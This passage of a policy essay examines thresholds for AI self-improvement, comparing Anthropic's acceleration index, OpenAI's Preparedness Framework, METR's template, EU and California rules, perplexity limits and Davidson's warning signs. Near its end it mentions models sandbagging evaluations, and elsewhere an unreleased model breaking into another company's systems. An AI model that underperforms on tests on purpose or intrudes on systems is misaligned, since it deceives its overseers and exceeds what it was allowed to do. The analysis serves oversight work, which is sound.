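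At this point, under the policy, Anthropic would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. It would also expand its security research and test its models' aims more systematically. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

### Whether the speed-up is general

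METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", those with a clear goal and a result that someone can check. That leaves open whether models are improving faster at everything or mainly at work that is easy to score.

Epoch AI studied a similar question for the whole industry in April. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to four measures of progress. It then tested how well each curve, fitted only to earlier data, predicted the next six months of scores. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it can fit every past point.

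| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Accelerated |
| METR's time horizons (logarithm) | Accelerated |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Accelerated |
| Index of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems | No sign of acceleration |

For the three measures that accelerated, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The result supports part of nostalgebraist's argument by showing that the pace of improvement can double around the time a new kind of training arrives.

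All three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. WeirdML also involves programming, but it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for these conditions. If so, the acceleration may be limited even within programming. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

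The study covers an earlier break than METR's, but the same problem could affect the AECI. Suppose that seven-tenths of an index's benchmarks cover programming and mathematics, where progress becomes 2.3 times as fast, and that the rest continue at their old pace. In a plain average, the overall acceleration is

0.7 × 2.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.9

A ratio of 1.9 could therefore come from an index in which nearly a third of the tests show no acceleration. The AECI also combines many benchmarks into one number, though not by plain averaging. Anthropic could show how general the speed-up is by publishing separate slope ratios for groups of benchmarks, including some for research judgment and vaguely defined work. If scores in those two areas stayed on their old trend, the bottlenecks in research would remain.

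### The index and the two decisions

The AECI drew attention to a change that Anthropic's older tests could no longer detect. Models had become too capable for the company's research tasks to measure further gains, whereas an index can keep measuring progress as long as someone adds harder benchmarks. METR could also repeat the AECI calculation under different assumptions, which would not have been possible with a survey of 18 employees. The results varied widely, which showed how much they depended on those assumptions.

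Anthropic introduced the index to rule out acceleration, but it never served that purpose because it showed a bend from its first publication. Anthropic then had to establish the cause of the bend from interviews, productivity estimates and internal records, most of which it kept private.

The number also did not determine either decision. In April, Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold, although the slope ratio was as high as 4.3. In November, it decided that it had, although METR's central estimate was only 1.9. Both decisions were defensible because the policy considers causes and expectations as well as the number.

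## Where to draw the line and who decides

Like Anthropic's policy, most other rules on self-improvement describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers. These thresholds are based on how well AI does research or on the speed of progress. Rules that use breadth mainly use it to identify which models need a closer look.

### What existing rules test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. The upper level, Critical, requires a model to be "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". A model can qualify by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" (a leading indicator) or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal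 progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" (a lagging indicator).

Neither level depends on how many kinds of task a model can do. A research scientist needs many skills, so the leading indicator implies some breadth within research, but a model that knew nothing about law or music could still meet it. The High level is also hard to apply, because someone could use the same records to argue that OpenAI's agents have reached it or that they haven't. The agents already do several workdays' worth of work for every human workday, which sounds like several assistants per researcher. Yet they fail more than half of short research tasks when they work alone, and a mid-career engineer would probably do much better.

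Half of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) list automated AI research or self-improvement as a risk. One of them, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, has a separate group of "Critical Capability Levels" for machine-learning research. It defines these levels as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm. Like the weaker version of the second premise, this definition is about what a model needs. A general count of abilities doesn't fit it, because an ability that isn't needed for the harm is not in the minimal set, however much it adds to a model's breadth.

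A general capability score does have a formal role in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. Under the template, a developer can skip expensive tests as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a cut-off on every one of several general benchmarks, in areas such as question answering, mathematics and programming. METR calls this the General Capability Threshold.
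- It also scores below the cut-offs on cheap tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The general score is only a first filter, because the developer has to test the model in depth for dangerous abilities if any condition fails.

It also doesn't quite measure breadth, since one high score is enough to trigger further tests. The specialist with a programming score of 250 and 30 in everything else would go on to the next stage, while a rule that counted domains would exempt it from further tests. The drawback is more false alarms. If each of ten benchmarks had an independent 5% chance of putting a harmless model over its cut-off, about 40% of harmless models would exceed at least one cut-off. The real figure would be lower because benchmark scores are strongly correlated.

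The EU's AI Act uses breadth to decide which models its rules for general-purpose AI cover. A model must display "significant generality" and be able to do a wide range of tasks competently. This is very close to measuring breadth by counting domains. The Act does not class a model as dangerous for passing this test. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice define their own risk tiers. According to METR, these tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

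California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, leaves even more to the developer. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk. A developer could use a breadth score for this, but the clause does not require one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's safety practices fit the Californian and European rules. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

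The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Such a list can work as a rough measure of breadth if a system must have several of the traits to be banned. If one trait is enough, the list works more like METR's filter, except that it leads to a ban instead of further tests. *Reason* magazine argued in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

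The consequences vary as much as the tests:

| Rule | Use of breadth | What follows when a model crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | None, beyond the skills of a research scientist | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | None as a count | Stronger precautions |
| METR's template | First filter, through general benchmarks | In-depth tests |
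| EU AI Act | Decides which models count as general-purpose | Legal duties for the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer | Whatever the developer's framework prescribes |

None of these rules halts development because of a breadth score alone. That is sensible, since breadth scores are much more useful for identifying models that need testing than for determining which ones are dangerous.

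### Choosing a cut-off

How cautious a line should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model with a given score could drive its own improvement. Acting on a false alarm costs F, and failing to act on a real danger costs M. A regulator should act when the expected cost of waiting is higher:

pM > (1 − p)F, so p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act at a probability of 2%. If it is only 4 times as bad, the regulator should wait until the probability is 20%. A first filter can therefore have a low cut-off, because a false alarm leads only to a few extra tests, but a halt needs a higher one.

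OpenAI's response to its Astra model gives some idea of F. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. Its new monitoring system also adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. Nobody has a comparable figure for M. The company bears most of F, while everyone shares M, so a company that considers only its own losses will set the line too high.

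The regulator also has to work out which score corresponds to a probability of 2% or 20%. Examiners in medicine and other professions often ask a panel to imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate how that candidate would do on each question. The panel's average becomes the pass mark. A panel could do the same for a breadth battery by imagining a system that is only just able to do AI research without help. But unlike medical examiners, who have met many newly qualified doctors, this panel would be estimating the scores of a kind of system nobody has seen. If three experts put its minimum score for research judgment at 40, 60 and 80, reporting only the average of 60 would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

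Existing models' scores can help to set a low cut-off, because a model that does worse than one already in wide use is unlikely to pose a new danger. METR's template leaves its cut-offs blank but lists reference scores. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. METR recommends a cut-off significantly below both the experts and the reference models, so a developer might choose 15%.

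Such cut-offs soon go out of date. Every leading model of 2026 would exceed cut-offs based on the models of early 2024, so the filter would no longer separate one leading model from another. There is also little experience with self-improvement to guide the choice. Anthropic has announced that it met its own threshold, but a regulator cannot fix a point on a general scale from that one case, because Anthropic relied on a forecast and the strength of the feedback loop depends on the laboratory as well as the model.

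### Turning points into months

Suppose experts expect systems to become able to drive their own improvement at a score of 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a number invented for this example. The experts' uncertainty about that score has a standard deviation of 5 points. The measured scores of new models have an error of about 2 points, which matches the width of Claude Fable 5's interval. The best score rises by 14 points a year, and precautions take six months to put in place.

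A regulator who wants a 95% chance of having those six months can calculate the line as follows:

1. Six months of progress is 7 points.
2. The combined error is √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 points.
3. A one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 times that, or 8.9 points.
4. The line is 190 − 7 − 8.9, or about 174.

If the experts' best estimate is right, this line gives 13.6 months of warning. More than half of that is insurance against error. Changing one input at a time gives:

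| Change | Line | Warning if 190 is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174.1 | 13.6 months |
| Scores have no measurement error | 174.8 | 13.0 months |
| Experts' uncertainty is halved | 177.7 | 10.5 months |
| Progress is twice as fast | 167.1 | 9.8 months |

A regulator would gain much more from research on how scores relate to self-improvement than from better benchmarks alone. Most of the uncertainty is about where the danger begins, and perfect measurement would move the line by less than a point.

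Growth matters even more if nobody updates the line. If progress doubles in speed and the line stays at 174, the chance of having six months falls from 95% to about 63%. A rule could avoid this by defining the line in months and having the regulator recalculate the score every quarter. Developers would then be less certain which future models the rule would cover.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

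OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a different general score as the basis for limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

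Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that "further transformative capabilities" will appear as loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, though Pachocki doesn't know what they will be. Lower loss means better prediction. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 49.7% at a loss of 0.70 and 50.7% at 0.68. The proposal is for developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

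The window is narrow, and it now offers less time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A model family would have taken 11 months to cross the window at the old pace and would take about six and a half weeks at the new one.

Perplexity on varied text seems like a natural measure of general ability, since predicting such text requires knowledge of many subjects. But OpenAI's published figures mainly measure how well models predict code, because they come from a fixed dataset taken from its own codebase. Other companies would also need a dataset that they could all use without training on it.

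A larger problem is that perplexity describes a model before the training that turns it into a reasoning model or an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. The Pro version of GPT-5.2 scores 29 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress.

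Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total log-loss of 900. One model divides the text into 1,300 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.69. The other divides it into 1,800 and gets 0.50, so it appears far beyond the limit. Davidmanheim objected that the proposal would disadvantage Anthropic because its models use more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Dividing by the number of words or characters would remove this distortion.

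A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Such limits need a scale that also measures people, as a psychometric battery does. But a battery that reports the share of adults a system outperforms has a maximum score of 100%, and any superintelligence would exceed what the battery can measure.

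### Whether OpenAI's line comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's Critical level is too permissive, impossible to measure and certified by the company itself. The leading indicator applies only once a model is better at research than the best people. The lagging indicator requires progress at five times its 2024 pace for several months. Six months at that pace would equal 30 months of ordinary progress, and the post puts the total at roughly three years. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

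The framework does not define a "generational" improvement or provide a test for a superhuman research scientist. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The upper end is more than three times the lower, so even a large acceleration could be hard to detect.

OpenAI also judges its own models. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations that senior management can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. According to the post, the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for this, including that OpenAI acknowledge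 it publicly and promise to remain more protective than the rival.

The complaint about lateness is convincing for the lagging indicator, but it matters less if the High level leads to enough preparation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that document, judges that the High level is not too high and that models below it aren't frightening in this respect. OpenAI describes High as the point by which it should have made significant progress on safety research and security. But the only specific safeguard it requires at that level for self-improvement is better security, so most of the protection still depends on the Critical level.

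The LessWrong post proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months at 50% success, and that an independent body make the decision. A good researcher might need about two months to write a paper that a leading conference would accept. The hope was that the proposal would leave roughly two years to prepare.

Much less time now remains. Two months is between eight and nine working weeks, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week is a little over three doublings short of the line. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would cross it in about 11 months.

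The proposed line is clearer than OpenAI's but not yet easy to measure. METR would need many tasks that take people several weeks to several months, and would have to pay experts to complete them. Three attempts at a single two-month task would take half a year of skilled work. METR already struggles to write valid tasks longer than 16 hours. The independent body would probably have to estimate the horizon from shorter tasks, and companies could dispute the estimate just as they can dispute the meaning of "superhuman".

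### Davidson's warning signs

An earlier proposal, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. It sets the dangerous level at AI that makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. At that pace, a laboratory whose better algorithms used to halve the computing power needed for training every year would halve it every four months, and after a year would need only an eighth as much.

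Davidson recommends pausing at either of two warning signs, unless strong protections are in place. One is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, if AI is a plausible cause. The long period makes one lucky discovery less likely to cause a false alarm, but it also delays the warning. If the pace of progress doubles every year, then by the time the 18-month average reaches twice the usual pace, the current pace is already 3.2 times the usual, above the dangerous level. The sign gives advance warning only if the pace takes longer than about 14 months to double.

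Davidson allows a shorter test, one year's worth of progress in six months, when AI is very likely to be the cause. In the same example, this test detects the change when the current pace is 2.4, about four months before the pace reaches 3. Good evidence about causes therefore allows earlier detection, which is one reason for laboratories to run randomised trials before they see an acceleration.

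The other warning sign is a model that can do many AI research tasks alone. Davidson suggests a rule-out test of ten such tasks, which measures breadth only within AI research. A laboratory could argue that a model which cannot do five of them will not speed up progress dramatically. If a model can do five or more, the laboratory would pause, give a few employees access and measure how much more productive they became.

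Whether five tasks is the right threshold depends on how research tasks combine. If the ten tasks take equal amounts of work and AI does four while people do the other six at their old speed, research can become at most 1.7 times as fast. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how easily work on some tasks can replace work on others, automating four tasks could multiply research output by up to 3.7, given unlimited computing power, and automating three could multiply it by up to 2.5. A cautious laboratory would investigate at four tasks rather than five.

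### Harmless generalists and dangerous specialists

Critics worry that broad tests burden the wrong systems. A cheap assistant that translates, summarises contracts and answers medical questions might pass seven of ten domains without being able to design an experiment, while a model built to improve training code might pass only two.

The harm these mistakes do depends on what happens to the models the test selects. Suppose that developers release 200 models in a year and that eight of them could greatly speed up AI research. Six of the eight are broad, and two are specialists. A breadth filter selects 50 models, including the six broad ones. If each selected model gets a week of further tests, evaluators spend 44 weeks on models that could not greatly speed up AI research. If developers must halt work on each selected model, 44 projects stop unnecessarily. In both cases the filter misses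 the two specialists.

A second criterion for choosing which models to test can catch specialists that a test of breadth misses. If a short test of AI research selects the two specialists and ten additional harmless models, evaluators have to examine 62 models instead of 50, but they miss none of the dangerous ones. METR's template uses cheap tests for particular hazards in this way. Its condition about biological data also catches models whose training suggests a danger that general benchmarks could overlook. A rule on self-improvement could have a similar condition for models that a developer has trained specifically on AI research.

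A law that applies only to models with "significant generality" may not cover some specialised models. But most specialised research agents use a general language model, which the law would probably still cover. The gap would matter more if developers learned to build capable research systems from much narrower models.

### Who should decide

In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements about thresholds to experts from government, business, universities and civil society. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. Answers ranged from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement:

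| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies should set them alone for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed far more about who should be involved than about what a threshold should look like. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, and the group was unusually divided over whether crossing a capability threshold should decide if development pauses. The survey therefore supports outside checks on a breadth score but provides little support for an automatic halt.

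Respondents from private companies were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a threshold, with an average of 0.5 compared with 1.33 for everyone else. This fits the concern about conflicts of interest, but the evidence is weak. Where Schuett and colleagues report such differences, the company averages are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that only about a dozen company respondents answered. They also acknowledge that they assumed in the survey that thresholds are worth having.

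Events at OpenAI in 2026 show why outsiders want a role in deciding where the line is. In July, after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems, experts disagreed about whether the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that OpenAI had to explain its threshold better if the break-in did not count as Critical. Another expert thought the level might require a more severe kind of security flaw. OpenAI's framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected systems, so both readings were reasonable.

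OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because it could not rule out Critical capabilities after tests and expert assessments. It then ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model met the threshold. The company controlled the evidence, the interpretation and the timing, and outsiders could do little except argue about the wording.

Giving a regulator sole control would create other problems, because the company understands its models better and holds most of the data. Under METR's template, the developer runs the tests, while a committee and a third party decide which capabilities the results rule out. Davidson would also require an outside organisation to approve any decision to increase capabilities rapidly. For a breadth threshold, the outside body should at least choose the domains and pass marks, since those choices, made before testing, can reverse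 a ranking. It would also need access to unreleased models and the right to publish its conclusion, even if the company redacts the evidence.

### Pressure on the score

Once a score has consequences, developers have a reason to change it without changing the risk. Schuett and colleagues' respondents recognised this problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a threshold gives them a reason to keep the official score low, and they have many ways to do so.

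A developer could lower a score by testing a model with a poor harness or too little time to reason, or by splitting one system into several narrow models. Setup alone can roughly halve a score, as it did for Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-3. Repeating a test may look honest, but it can also distort the result if the developer reports the lowest score. Suppose a model is truly one point above a line and every run has an independent error of 2 points. A single run would fall below the line 31% of the time, but the lowest of five runs would do so 84% of the time.

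A regulator can counter these methods by testing the full system a laboratory uses, requiring the laboratory to report every result, and fixing the number of runs in advance. A model could also deliberately underperform, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI proposes to handle this with better testing methods or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could probably raise a model's perplexity without much effect on the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to manipulate, though deliberately sabotaging performance on a known dataset would be simple. They agree that a limit on the early stage of training would not be enough. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, because limits on individual models let a company keep improving its algorithms,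 so it could make a sudden leap when the limits end.

Commercial pressure partly offsets a company's incentive to underreport its models' capabilities, because a company that wants customers and investors will publish the highest scores it can. If the regulator uses the same tests, a company that reports 60% to the regulator and advertises 90% has to explain the difference. This check does not work for models that a company keeps for its own research, and those are the models most likely to contribute to self-improvement first.

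Companies can also change the rule instead of the score. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework in the same month that it found Astra might have reached the Critical level. Constantin reports that, according to the company, the document mostly dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems it builds. That is plausible, and OpenAI still applied the Critical level to Astra two weeks later. METR's template would require a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and would require a public record of earlier versions. A stricter rule would apply the old threshold to every model already in training, so a company could not move the threshold for a model about to cross it.
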